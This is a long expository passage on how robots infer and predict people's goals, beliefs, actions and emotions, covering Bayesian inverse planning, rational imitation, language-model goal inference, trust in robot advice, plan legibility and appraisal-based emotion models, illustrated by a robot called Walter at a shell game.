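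Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum tested whether people make joint inferences of this kind in *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2011). In their example, a student leaves his office to buy lunch from one of three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese or Mexican, but the campus has only two parking spots for them. From his door he can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. Most observers conclude that he wanted Mexican food and had expected to find it behind the building. A program that considers only the objects in the scene as possible goals could not reach that conclusion, because the Mexican truck isn't there.

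Participants watched many variations of this scene and rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had believed was in the hidden spot. The analysis covered 16 people and 54 scenes. It excluded another 24 scenes in which the animation stopped halfway, because many participants found those confusing. The full model's inferences correlated with the human ratings at 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. The correlations were 0.67 for desires and 0.11 for beliefs in a version that assumed the student knew every truck's location. They were 0.61 and 0.39 in a third version, which gave him beliefs but never updated them when he looked round the corner.

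The model inferred people's desires better than their beliefs. Baker and colleagues suggest that this is because actions show desires more clearly. When a person wants a drink, her hand moves towards the glass, but no movement points so directly to what she thinks is in it. This is a problem for a robot that is trying to help, because a mistaken belief is often what it could correct.

Most of the model's largest errors came from a few scenes in which the student took a longer route than any combination of desires and beliefs could justify. People watching these scenes still formed an opinion about him, but the model could only attribute his route to noise, so it could infer little about him.

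Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, set out the fuller calculation. It multiplies four probabilities:

- that the person would see certain things from where she is;
- that seeing them would change her earlier belief in a certain way;
- that, with the new belief and her desires, she would act as she did;
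- that she had those desires and that earlier belief to begin with, in that situation.

For the shell game, the first of these is her view of the shuffle, which Walter could estimate from where she was standing. An observer can also use the same calculation to learn about the world. If the student goes round the building and doesn't come back, an observer who can't see the far spot can infer that there is probably a truck there that he likes better than the Korean one. A robot without X-ray vision could learn a good deal this way from people who know more than it does.

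### Deliberate and forced detours

A person may take an odd route because they hold a false belief or because they meant to go that way. Developmental psychologists have found that infants distinguish odd actions that people choose from those they are forced into. In one experiment, 14-month-olds who had seen an adult switch on a lamp with her head did the same. In a later experiment, the adult's hands were occupied, and the children tended to use their own hands, apparently inferring that she had used her head only because she had no free hand.

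Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *Rational imitation for robots*, built a version of this with two Naos. One robot, the demonstrator, walked to a target while the other, the imitator, observed it. The imitator then used its own planner to work out how it would have made the same journey, taking into account any obstacles in the demonstrator's way. It compared the two routes with the formula

ΔE = |E(observed) − E(planned)| × S

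where E is the estimated energy cost of a route, which the experimenters approximated by its length. S is a weight for how noticeable each part of the demonstration is, and they fixed it at 1. If ΔE fell below a threshold, the imitator treated the end point as the only goal. Otherwise it added the halfway point of the observed route as a subgoal, planned again, and kept adding points until the costs roughly matched.

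Suppose the direct route is 2 m long and the demonstrator walks 3 m. If nothing blocked the direct route, the imitator's own plan is 2 m long, and the imitator infers from the 1 m difference that the demonstrator wanted to pass through a particular place on the way. If a barrier blocked the direct route, the imitator's own plan is also about 3 m long, so the barrier accounts for the extra distance.

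The imitator robot accordingly went straight to the target when the demonstrator robot did. When the demonstrator made an unnecessary detour, the imitator copied the detour by going through the halfway point. When obstacles forced the demonstrator to make the detour, the imitator took the direct route from its own starting position.

In a fourth condition, the experimenters programmed the demonstrator to make the detour but also added obstacles that would have forced it to. The imitator treated the detour as forced. Vanderelst and Winfield take this to confirm that their method tests only whether the surroundings are enough to explain the route, not what the demonstrator intended. At home, someone who always goes round by the window because she likes the view could appear to have no interest in the window on a day when a chair blocks the direct way.

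In a second experiment, the demonstrator was more efficient than the imitator expected. The imitator's map was missing part of the arena, so it had been taking a needless detour. When it saw the demonstrator walk straight across the missing part, the costs again failed to match, and it added points from the observed route until it had a shorter path. A person who takes an unexpectedly good route may likewise know something the robot doesn't.

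With this method, nobody has to give the robot a list of possible subgoals, because the robot takes them from the route itself. But every subgoal it finds is a place the demonstrator passed through, and the method cannot represent a false belief. If a woman walks the long way round because she wrongly thinks a door is locked, the robot will conclude that she wanted to go that way.

Path length is also a fair measure of effort for a robot walking at constant speed, but less so for a person with a bad knee who avoids stairs. Winfield classifies this experiment as pure simulation, which was possible because both robots were Naos.

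### Using a language model to predict the actions

Inverse planning requires a lot of forward planning, because the robot has to work out what a person with each possible goal would do. The number of possible goals grows quickly with the number of things a person might want. In the 2011 food-truck study, the model allowed seven strengths of desire for each of three trucks. That makes 343 combinations, and Baker and colleagues had to find an approximate solution to a separate planning problem for each. A fourth truck would bring the total to 2,401, and an ordinary kitchen contains far more than four things that someone might want.

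Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, use a language model to infer a person's goal. In their experiment, a person and a robot arm build a structure together out of coloured pieces, in a task based on the board game La Boca. Each has a picture, hidden from the other, of how the finished structure should look from their own side. The robot considers four pictures the person might have and initially gives each a probability of 25%. For each picture, the language model suggests what a person who had it would plausibly do next. The model then scores how well its suggestions match what the person has done so far, and these scores replace P(actions | goal) in Bayes' rule. A conventional program checks that every move the robot proposes is physically possible.

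Five graduate students each worked with three versions of the robot. They needed 5.2 steps on average with the full system and 6.4 with a version without goal inference, which had the same language model but did not estimate the person's picture. The third version used reinforcement learning: it had learned by trial and error, playing with a partner program trained alongside it. Only one student finished the task with this version, and the other four gave up in frustration after 8 to 14 steps. Average trust scores were 68.6 beforehand, 84.9 after the full system, 81.1 after the version without goal inference, and 57.1 after the reinforcement learning version.

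Comparing the first two versions is the fair test of goal inference, but a difference of 1.2 steps among five people is only suggestive. The average probability of the correct picture rose at each update, but there were only two updates per game. In simulation, two reinforcement-learning programs playing together succeeded every time, in five steps on average. Two language-model planners succeeded in only 60% of their games and took 12 steps on average. Every student finished with the language-model robot in about half as many steps, so the students were probably doing much of the coordinating.

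This system avoids the computation that exact planning requires, but it is harder to know how far to trust its confidence. In the two-cup example, an engineer could see how the parameter b turned three steps into 95% confidence. The language model's scores have no such parameter. In future work, Mangalindan and colleagues plan to make the model's stated probabilities match how often it is right, and to have the robot ask for clarification when it is unsure. Asking seems at least as promising, since a person building something with a robot will usually be happy to say what she is building.

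The task was also easier than the shell game in that the robot had to infer a hidden goal but not a false belief, because both partners could see all the pieces and every move.

### Goals that are not on the list

The person's real picture was always one of the four on the robot's list. In a home, nobody can guarantee that the list includes the right one. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the goals on the list, so if the woman is walking to the door behind the left cup, a robot that knows only about cups will still be 95% sure that she wants the left cup.

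A partial remedy is to add an entry for "something else", under which steps in either direction are equally likely. If the three entries start with equal probability and b is 1, three steps to the left give the left cup 73% and "something else" 23%. If she takes two steps left and two right, "something else" becomes the most likely entry, at 45%. The robot still doesn't know what she is doing, but it has a reason to hold back or ask.

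In the workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), Sveta Paster Shainkopf and Reuth Mirsky criticise existing methods, including inverse planning, for depending on fixed, hand-made descriptions of each task. They propose using partially ordered plans instead, which record the actions a goal requires and which of them must come before others, but leave the rest of the order open.

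Their example is making pancakes. Eggs, flour and sugar can go into the bowl in any order, so a robot that stored complete sequences would need six for those three steps, and more than 3.6 million for ten ingredients. A partially ordered plan needs only one diagram, with arrows from each ingredient to the mixing and from the mixing to the frying. A robot using it could recognise pancake-making whether the person starts with the eggs or the sugar, and could explain its guess without listing every possible sequence.

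Shainkopf and Mirsky have a language model draw up the diagrams. It sorts a set of actions into categories such as preparation and cooking, then writes out several plausible ways of reaching the goal. The system extracts a rough diagram from these. The language model then checks each arrow to see whether the first action has to come before the second, and the system deletes the arrows that fail. Shainkopf and Mirsky have not yet tried the method on a robot that watches people. Describing a known goal should take much less work with this method, but a robot will still misread someone who is pursuing a goal that nobody thought to include.

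### Habits, biases and acting for the robot's benefit

Inverse planning assumes that people act on the world to get what they want. Once they know that a robot is watching, they may also act to influence the robot. A woman who has noticed that Walter misses small movements might exaggerate the sweep of her arm when she reaches for a cup. In another paper from the workshop volume that Alon and colleagues edited, Sammie Katt and Samuel Kaski model users who choose their feedback to influence an AI system's estimate of what they like. In simulations, users who understood the system correctly got much better results than users who gave accurate scores, while users who misunderstood it could make the results worse. A robot that assumed such feedback was accurate would misread both groups, and people could mislead it on purpose even more easily.

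Habits cause a different problem, because noisy rationality treats people's departures from the best action as random. Random errors tend to cancel out over a long walk, but a habit pushes the estimate in the same direction every time. Suppose the woman always sets off round the table to the left, whichever cup she wants. Her first three steps are equally likely under both goals, so the correct probability stays at 50%. A robot that assumes b = 1 and has no model of the habit will give one cup a probability of 95%. Lowering b to 0.3 brings this down to 71%, but the robot then learns more slowly from all her other moves.

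Patrício and Jamshidnejad (2022), in *Mathematical Models of Theory of Mind*, make a broader version of this criticism. They call the framework highly promising but object that it idealises rationality and leaves out emotions, personality and the biases that often affect people's thinking. Their own model includes all of these and adjusts the links between them for each individual. They tested it with 15 volunteers and report precise predictions of what those people would think and do.

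A model like this may well suit a robot that lives with someone for years. But each added trait is another possible explanation for the same behaviour, and there is a proof that a person's preferences cannot be told apart from her biases by behaviour alone. In practice, a robot would have to see the same person pursue several goals, or ask her, before it could recognise that something she does is a habit.

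Learning a person's habits would be worthwhile, because a habit can be very useful for predicting her next action even when it reveals nothing about her goal. If she always puts the sugar in first, whether she is making pancakes or a cake, the robot can't tell from this which one she is making, but it can have the sugar ready before she reaches for it.

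## Predicting the next action and the reaction to the robot

To have the sugar ready, a robot must predict what someone will reach for next, but it doesn't always need to infer why. The three main ways of predicting an action differ in how much information they use beyond the person's current movement.

| Method | Input | Output | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight-line extrapolation | Current position, direction and speed | A path for the next few seconds | The person turns, stops or makes way for the robot |
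| Planning from an inferred goal | A goal, a belief and a map | The steps that someone with that goal would sensibly take | The goal is wrong, or the person takes her usual route instead of the best one |
| A model learned from recorded behaviour | Earlier journeys or actions, plus the current one so far | Probabilities for the next action or the destination | The person is unlike those in the records |

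### Straight lines in a corridor

Extrapolation works better than it sounds. Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018), in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, tested it in a corridor 2.2 m long and 1 m wide. One e-puck robot had to get from one end to the other while staying at least 22 cm from five others, which wandered about, standing in for people absorbed in their smartphones. The robot used the same kind of consequence engine as in the experiments with the hole, and predicted that each of the others would go straight until it met a wall or another robot. It heavily penalised any move that would bring one of them too close, then took the best move left.

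For comparison, the same robot made the journey without predicting anything, heading straight for the far end and dodging only at the last moment. Over 54 real runs of each kind, prediction cut the share of time that another robot was too close from 25.2% to 2.0%. It also lengthened the average journey from 1.93 m to 2.65 m, and from 19.6 to 31.6 seconds. Winfield later wrote that the likelihood of another robot coming too close fell to zero. That is nearly true of the simulated runs, where another robot was too close 0.3% of the time, but not of the real ones.

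The robot had two advantages it would not have on a street. A motion-capture system gave it everyone's position, and its simulator ran the same control program as the five wanderers, so it could predict their swerves unusually well. But Winfield points out that people also use very simple models of strangers on a pavement, and predicting that someone will keep moving in a straight line is often good enough for the next second or two.

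### From a goal to the next step

Predicting that someone will keep walking in a straight line soon fails when she has to go round a table. A robot that has inferred her goal can predict the bend by running its planner forwards, but it may still be less certain of her next step than of her goal. In the earlier two-cup example, which assumed that the woman steps towards her target 73% of the time, three steps to the left gave a 95% probability that she was heading for the left cup. The probability that her fourth step is also to the left is only 0.95 × 0.73 + 0.05 × 0.27, or about 71%. Planning from a goal is therefore better at predicting where someone will end up than at predicting each movement on the way.

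### Learning from recorded behaviour

A program can learn from examples how people behave, without assuming that they plan. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) introduced ToMnet, an early neural network of this kind, which had three parts. The first reduced an agent's behaviour in past episodes to a short list of numbers describing its character. The second did the same for its behaviour so far in the current episode. The third combined both with the present scene and produced probabilities for the agent's next move, the object it would take and the places it would pass through.

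The agents were programs that moved around small grids containing a few coloured objects. If an agent had once made a detour to reach a distant object, the network predicted that it would go for that object again from any starting point. If the agent had taken the nearest object, the network mostly predicted that it would take whatever was nearby next time.

Rabinowitz and colleagues also built a version of the Sally-Anne test. The agents could see only two squares in each direction, and the experimenters sometimes swapped the objects when an agent was too far away to notice. The network saw the whole grid, but it correctly predicted that the agent would head back to where its favourite object had been. Nobody had programmed in a rule about what agents can see, and the network behaved in much the same way even when its training included no swaps. However, it overestimated how much distant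 changes would affect the agents.

ToMnet did worse on agents unlike those in its training data. A network trained on fairly predictable agents was less accurate on erratic ones, and vice versa, although training on a mixture helped. A robot that had learned from office workers would probably start with the wrong expectations in a care home. For ToMnet to report beliefs as well as actions, the researchers had to train it on the agents' internal estimates of where things were, and nobody can supply such data for people.

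*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, November 2026) presents a network that estimates beliefs and desires separately, so that an engineer can inspect and change them. Simulated pedestrians walk around a map with 24 destinations in six categories, such as places to eat. Each walker has stable preferences and may wrongly believe that up to five of the places are closed. The network receives ten of a walker's earlier journeys, five recent ones and the current journey so far. From the past journeys, it estimates how much the walker likes each place and which places the walker thinks are closed. For instance, a walker that has stopped going to a favourite café may think it has shut. The network then predicts the walker's destination from these estimates and the current path.

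Halfway through a journey, the network's first guess was right 36% of the time, compared with 35% for inverse planning and 12% for a program that only counted past visits. By the end of the journey, inverse planning was right 93% of the time and the network 56%. But the simulated walkers took nearly the shortest route, as inverse planning assumes. Real people dawdle and wander, so the experiment cannot show which method would work better for them.

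Keeping beliefs and desires separate did not make the network less accurate. When walkers had combinations of false beliefs that were not in the training data, it identified 52% of their destinations by the end of the journey. A similar network, trained on the same labels but not required to predict through explicit beliefs and desires, identified 44%.

Doering and colleagues then edited the estimates to see whether the predictions changed sensibly. Giving a walker the preferences of one looking for something specific, such as food, raised the probability of the matching places by 13 to 34 percentage points on average, depending on how they made the edit. Setting the walker's belief so that its actual destination was closed lowered that destination's probability by only about 1.5 points, or 2.4 points for walkers from outside the training group. Removing the belief component changed the accuracy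 by less than one point. The network evidently predicted mostly from preferences and the path, so it would be little help with a false belief like the woman's.

The researchers also put the simulated walkers into the edited states to see where they would actually go. The network's top prediction matched the walker's new destination in only 6% to 22% of cases. A helper has to make this kind of prediction, because telling someone where the ball is changes what she believes.

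### When the robot is part of the scene

None of the five wanderers in the corridor had a model of the robot that was predicting them. In a follow-up that Winfield calls the pedestrian experiment, two robots with the same prediction software walked towards each other. In four of five runs they passed without trouble, usually because one turned aside first. In the other run, each predicted that the other would carry straight on, so both turned at the same moment into each other's path and did the short "dance" that pedestrians do before getting past. Blum and colleagues had foreseen this problem and expected small random differences between the robots to resolve it.

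Both forecasts would have been fine for someone who hadn't noticed the robot. A helper robot can't ignore its own influence, because it is trying to change what the person does.

Suppose there are two cups and the woman is heading for the wrong one. She will lose 10 there and would win 10 at the right one. If Walter points at the right cup, she follows with probability *p* and otherwise carries on. Pointing is then worth

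10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10

Pointing is worth 20*p* − 10, which is 8 if *p* is 0.9 but −2 if *p* is 0.4. Walter's other option is to block her way, so that she neither wins nor loses. Blocking is worth −*c*, where *c* is how much she would mind being overruled by a robot. Pointing is better whenever 20*p* − 10 is greater than −*c*. At *p* = 0.4, Walter should block her if she would mind only a little (*c* = 1) and point if she would mind a lot (*c* = 5), even though she would then probably lose. The Ethical Layer in effect set *p* to 1 and *c* to 0.

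The reason she might not follow Walter also matters. If she merely ignores it, she will carry on to the wrong cup, but if she thinks it works for the swindler, she may deliberately avoid whichever cup it points at. If she does so 60% of the time, pointing at the *wrong* cup is worth 2, and a robot that maximised only her winnings would mislead her for her own good. She would then see that it had pointed at an empty cup, which would confirm her suspicions. A designer who wants an honest robot has to add honesty as a separate requirement.

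### How often people follow advice

Measured values of *p* vary a lot. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people followed an automated adviser on 74.6% of the trials in which it was right, but also on 68% of those in which it was wrong. If the woman followed correct advice at the same rate, pointing would be worth about 4.9. How much people said they trusted the adviser accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in how often they followed it, so asking someone whether she trusts a robot is a poor way to estimate *p*.

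People learn to tell good advisers from bad ones if they find out who was right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants answer 30 reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an adviser, usually an AI chat assistant. Some assistants always argued for the correct answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the accurate assistants 67% of the time and the inaccurate ones 21%. Without this feedback, the inaccurate assistants persuaded them 48% of the time and the accurate ones 38%.

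Participants tended to rely heavily on the assistants from the start, and relied on them less only after seeing evidence of mistakes. In an experiment that compared AI with human advisers, they followed the AI 83% of the time and the humans 65%. These were on-screen conversations, which offer many more ways to persuade someone than pointing does, but the finding about feedback probably applies to pointing too. The player in a shell game finds out whether Walter was right as soon as she lifts the cup, whereas someone who takes a robot's advice about diet may not find out for years.

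Studies with robots also suggest that people trust them too readily. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) examined cases where a family healthcare robot contradicts a person's memory. Participants tended to side with the robot, and their most common explanation was that the person had misremembered or overlooked something. Many were likely to follow the robot's recommendation even when they suspected a malfunction or third-party interference.

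Trust can also depend on the robot's manner. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (Manor, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), 80 students took turns with a robot dog to search outdoors for cubes, some of which carried symbols needed to crack a code. A hidden researcher steered the dog, which either found useful cubes or made frequent mistakes. The dog also either followed the student around and did a "happy dance" when the student found a useful cube, or kept its distance. Students with an attentive but incompetent dog reported about as much trust in its abilities as students with a competent one. Reporting trust in a robot is not the same as following its advice, but the result suggests that a robot could raise *p* without giving better advice.

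Confidence can have a similar effect. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) reports that people in some of its test groups were more likely to follow a wrong AI helper when it was overconfident, and less likely when its confidence matched its accuracy. Walter should therefore make clear when its X-ray vision is unreliable, even though this will lower *p*.

How readily people follow advice also affects when it is worth giving. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) tested a program that learned when to show people extra information, and found that the program helped more when people followed the advice. If someone usually ignores a robot, timing its advice better won't help much.

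### Revising the estimate from her reply

Averages like these give the robot a starting value for *p*, which it should revise once it sees how this woman responds. Suppose she is equally likely to be someone who trusts Walter and follows its pointing 90% of the time, or someone who distrusts it and follows its pointing 20% of the time. That makes *p* 55%, so pointing is worth 1. Walter points, and she sees it but keeps going. A trusting woman would keep going one time in ten and a distrusting woman eight times in ten, so the chance that she trusts Walter falls from a half to one in nine. *p* is now about 28%, and pointing again is worth −4.4. Walter should try something else, such as blocking her or explaining how it knows where the ball is.

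Her trust will also change with Walter's record. Manor and colleagues cite work by Xu and Howard, who found that people tended to keep trusting robots that performed well at the start, while early mistakes typically led to a lasting decline in trust. So Walter should perhaps not point in the first round unless it is sure.

A robot can learn more from a spoken reply than from a gesture. The robot that called out "danger!" stopped intervening as soon as it heard "ok, understood", but people also say "ok" out of politeness or to be left alone. Suppose half the people in that position know about the hazard, and that 95% of those who know and 30% of those who don't would give this answer. The answer then raises the probability that the person knows from 50% to 76%.

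Whether the remaining 24% justifies stepping in depends on what she stands to lose. If she is only risking a small bet, the robot should leave her alone. If she is walking towards a hole, it should ask a question she can't answer just by being polite, such as what she thinks is in front of her. A specific answer is much better evidence than a polite one. If the woman at the gaming table says she knows where the ball is and is losing on purpose, Walter has little reason to doubt her.

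### What she thinks the robot thinks

Whether the woman follows Walter depends largely on what she thinks it knows and wants. To predict this, Walter needs second-order theory of mind, the ability to model what others think about its own goals, beliefs or next action. In the pedestrian experiment, each robot had only a first-order model, which predicted that the other would go straight on. With a second-order model, a robot would also predict that the other robot expects it to go straight on and will therefore turn aside. This would have helped if only one robot had such a model. If both did, both would keep going and meet in the middle, so they would also need a convention, such as keeping left, or a way to signal their intentions.

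*What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) tested second-order modelling with a virtual learner that people taught on a screen. The teacher knew a rule for sorting cards into two bins, such as red cards in the first, blue cards in the second and green cards in either. The cards also differed in shape, number and fill. The teacher placed one card at a time, the learner commented on what it had worked out, and the teacher ended the session once sure that the learner knew the rule.

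People teaching such a rule tend to keep showing red and blue cards and forget to rule out the alternatives, so they may think the learner has understood when several rules still fit. The second-order learner kept an estimate of what the teacher thought it knew and compared this with what it did know. If the gap grew too large, it told the teacher, with comments such as "It seems like you want me to know the Class is Shape", followed by an alternative it had not yet ruled out.

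Thirty people each taught this learner and two others that did not model the teacher. For a fair comparison, the other two learners could also make two comments at once. One did so at random times and the other whenever the second-order model would have. After double comments, people chose more informative cards for the second-order learner than for either of the others. They also rated its feedback more useful, at 3.6 on average against 3.1 for each of the others. But they were no more confident that it had understood them, and the sessions were not significantly shorter. Many participants said they couldn't tell the learners apart. Callaghan and colleagues think the task was too simple to show larger benefits. That is plausible, but for now the practical gain is small.

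### Making the robot's own goal obvious

A robot can also use second-order theory of mind to choose movements that people will interpret correctly. An action is legible if someone watching can easily tell what it is for. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) describes a robot that in effect does inverse planning on itself, from the observer's point of view, and prefers a plan that makes its true goal stand out.

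Their method measures how sensible an action looks for a goal by dividing the length of the best route to the goal by the length of the best route that includes what the observer has seen. Suppose rooms A and B lie off the same corridor, each 10 m away. If the robot sets off down the corridor towards A, the ratio is 1 for both rooms, and an observer can only guess. If it leaves by a side door instead, its route to A is 12.5 m, while the route to B that way is 20 m. The ratios are now 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B. The odds in favour of A are exp(difference/τ), where the difference is between the two ratios and τ sets how strongly the observer responds to it. With τ at 0.1, the odds are exp(3), or about 20 to 1, so the extra 2.5 m raises the observer's confidence in A from 50% to 95%.

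The robot must do this calculation using the observer's map, which may differ from its own. Persiani and Hellström give the example of a scout robot searching a building full of toxic gas while a commander follows its position on a screen. The robot has detected obstacles that the commander doesn't know about. To make its destination clear, it avoids the other rooms by taking a longer route, partly over obstacles. A route legible only to someone who knew about the obstacles could easily have confused the commander.

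Making a robot's plan more legible can also make it much longer. Persiani and Hellström tested their method on nine standard sets of planning problems, choosing among up to 200 plans for each problem. When they ignored length, the most legible plans scored on average 54% higher for legibility than the shortest plans, but were about twice as long. In some sets they were three to six times as long, because the robot could keep making its goal clearer by going in loops. With a moderate penalty for length, the gain in legibility fell to 16% and the plans were still 36% longer. All these tests used a formula in place of a human observer, and the researchers do not yet know whether people would read the plans in the same way.

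Persiani and Hellström cite a 2015 study of simpler movements, in which Anca Dragan and colleagues asked people to work alongside a robot arm and act on their prediction of its goal. In that study, legible movements made the collaboration more fluent, and people preferred them to movements that were merely efficient. This suggests that Walter should raise its arm well clear of the left cup when reaching for the middle one.

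The woman can't tell from movement alone why Walter is pointing. Winfield worries that an elderly person may have no idea how her care robot works, or the wrong idea, and will lose trust in it when it does something that makes no sense to her. He proposes letting her ask questions such as "what would you do if I fell down?" The robot would run that situation in its internal simulation and describe what it predicts it would do. She could then decide, before she needed its help, how far to rely on it.

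## What it takes to know that losing money is unpleasant

Predicting that the woman will lift the left cup does not settle whether Walter should do anything about it. Walter also has to predict how she will feel when she finds nothing there. When Vanderelst and Winfield ask that Walter "know" losing money is unpleasant, they could mean any of three things:

- Walter's program stores a negative number for the outcome "she loses";
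- Walter has a model that predicts when a loss will upset her, and how much;
- Walter has felt what it is like to lose.

The easiest way to represent the unpleasantness of losing money is to store a number for it, and the Ethical Layer's distance-based score was a version of this. The number is enough for choosing between a win and a loss when nothing else is at stake. But it stays the same whether a player was sure of winning or half expected to lose, so Walter couldn't use it to decide which of two players to help first, or whether a player will need comforting afterwards.

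A robot can predict that losing money will be unpleasant for someone without being able to feel that unpleasantness itself. Similarly, a doctor who has never had a kidney stone can know that it hurts, roughly how much, and what will relieve it. The equations in this section have no feelings, yet they predict people's ratings of happiness from a few numbers. The numbers in the equations come from people with feelings, but a machine can use them once somebody has collected them. Feeling may matter more for motivation, since a robot could perfectly predict how someone will react to a loss without caring about it.

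Walter therefore needs the predictive model. In psychology, an appraisal is a person's evaluation of an event against what she wanted and expected, and appraisal theories hold that her emotions depend on it. Spilling a coffee, missing a bus and falling off a bicycle have little in common physically, but in each case someone unexpectedly loses something she wanted to keep. A robot that can recognise this pattern doesn't need a separate entry for every mishap.

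The expectation is part of the prediction error, which is the outcome received minus the outcome expected. Suppose the woman bets £10 and would win £10 by choosing correctly. If she is 80% sure of her cup, she expects to gain 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = £6 on average, so losing leaves her £16 below her expectation. If she knows she is guessing among three cups, she expects to lose about £3.33, so the same loss leaves her about £6.67 below her expectation. To predict her disappointment, Walter has to use her estimate of the odds, which may be very different from its own.

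### What observers expect a gambler to feel

Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2015), in *Affective cognition*, worked out how people use such information to judge someone else's emotions. They had 100 online participants watch stick figures spin a wheel with three prizes, such as $25, $60 and $100. After each spin, the participants rated from 1 to 9 how strongly the figure felt each of eight emotions.

The researchers tried seven features of the spin as predictors. These included how far the prize fell short of the best one on the wheel, how unlikely it was, and how close the pointer came to a different prize. For most of the emotions, three features were enough: the amount won, the prediction error (PE), and the size of the prediction error regardless of direction, written |PE|. The equation for happiness, with amounts in dollars, was

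happiness = 4.515 + 0.0386 × win + 0.0350 × PE − 0.0177 × |PE|

The last term makes a shortfall count for more than an equally large surplus. The table applies this equation, and the matching one for disappointment, to a figure who wins $60 on three different wheels.

| Average prize on the wheel | Prediction error | Predicted happiness | Predicted disappointment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $40 | +$20 | 7.2 | 2.5 |
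| $60 | 0 | 6.8 | 3.0 |
| $80 | −$20 | 5.8 | 4.3 |

The same prize makes the figure 1.4 points less happy when it is $20 below expectation than when it is $20 above. The surplus adds about 0.35 points, while the shortfall takes away 1.05. The amount won had no significant effect on anger once the equation included the prediction error, so observers evidently thought that someone could win money and still be angry about it.

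A near miss also had a small effect, which Ong and colleagues could detect once they pooled the ratings of 690 people. If the pointer stopped on $60 right beside the $100 sector, observers judged the figure to be slightly less happy, as if the prize had been about $2 smaller. A player who picks the cup next to the right one may feel something similar.

The same knowledge also helps people infer what happened from how someone feels. In a second experiment, a grey square hid the result of the spin, and 122 participants saw only how the figure supposedly felt. They judged how likely each of the three prizes was. Applying Bayes' rule to the equations from the first experiment reproduced their judgments fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.81. A robot that returns to the room and finds the woman miserable could reason in this way about what happened at the table.

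A robot will usually know something about the result and also be able to see the person's face. When participants saw both, a model that combined the two, giving more weight to the clearer one, correlated with their judgments at 0.81, compared with 0.73 for a model that used only the face and 0.69 for one that used only the result. A robot also needs to interpret words in light of the result. Observers who read only that a figure had exclaimed "dang" rated its happiness at 2.66. For one large win, observers rated happiness at 8.18 when they saw the win by itself and 8.75 when "dang" followed it, presumably because they took the word as delighted disbelief.

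These gamblers were much simpler than the woman in the shell game. They could not lose money on any of the wheels, so the experiments measured reactions to winning less than expected, and the equation may not hold for real losses. The gamblers also made no decisions, and observers could safely assume that all of them wanted as much money as possible. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that in more general situations an observer would first have to infer the person's goals.

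### "Split or Steal"

*Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) added that step, using a game from the British television show *Golden Balls* in which two players secretly choose whether to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, each takes half. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. A player who cared only about money would never do better by splitting, yet contestants split about half the time.

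The model first uses inverse planning to infer a player's wants and expectations from her choice. It then computes how she would appraise the result, and uses those appraisals to predict 20 emotions, including envy, guilt, relief and joy.

Inverse planning needs a formula for how much each choice is worth to her. In simplified notation, it is

U(choice) = Σ P(other's choice) × [M × v(money − r) − A × v(ahead) − B × v(behind)]

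The sum runs over the other player's two possible choices, each weighted by how likely she thinks it is. "Money" is what she would take home, "ahead" is how much more she would get than the other player, and "behind" is how much less. M, A and B are weights between 0 and 1 for how much she cares about money, about not taking more than her share, and about not ending up with less than the other player. The reference point, r, is what she expected to win before she learned the size of the pot. Taking home less than r feels like a loss to her, even though she is richer than when she arrived. The function v is a logarithm with a plus or minus sign, so each extra dollar matters less than the one before.

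Suppose the pot is $100, she had expected to win $20, and all three weights are 0.5. Suppose also that v(x) is the natural logarithm of 1 + |x|, with a minus sign when x is negative. The four possible results are then worth the following to her:

| Result | She takes home | Money term | Fairness terms | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both split | $50 | 1.72 | 0 | 1.72 |
| She steals, he splits | $100 | 2.20 | −2.31 | −0.11 |
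| She splits, he steals | $0 | −1.52 | −2.31 | −3.83 |
| Both steal | $0 | −1.52 | 0 | −1.52 |

Stealing the whole pot brings her twice as much money as sharing it but is worth less to her. She gets nothing in either of the last two rows, but she minds much more when he has taken the money she was willing to share.

With these weights, splitting is the better choice only if she thinks he is more than about 56% likely to split. An observer who sees her split can therefore infer that she probably trusted him and will be shocked if he steals. If she steals, the observer can infer that she was probably less trusting or less concerned about fairness, and should predict a different reaction if he steals too and she gets nothing.

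Because the game is televised, Houlihan and colleagues added three more terms, all about reputation. The player wants viewers to conclude that she is not greedy, that she doesn't like taking advantage of people, and that she won't let others take advantage of her. To weigh these, she has to predict what viewers will infer from her choice, which takes second-order theory of mind.

The appraisals compare what she got with what she expected, and with what she would have got if either she or the other player had chosen differently. The model makes such comparisons for money, fairness and reputation, and represents them and her surprise at the other player's choice with 19 numbers. Houlihan and colleagues then used emotion ratings from 554 observers to learn how the appraisals relate to each emotion. For instance, gratitude was higher when the other player could have taken everything but didn't.

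They tested the model against the predictions of another 1,512 observers, who also saw a photograph and a brief description of each player, such as "Software engineer at Google". They compared it with one version that left out what a player's choice revealed about her and another that included only money. The scores in the table measure agreement with the observers, and 1 would mean identical ratings.

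| Version of the model | Agreement on the emotions | Agreement on how individual players differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full model | 0.854 | 0.439 |
| Without inferring preferences and beliefs from the choice | 0.762 | 0.089 |
| Money only | 0.663 | 0.116 |

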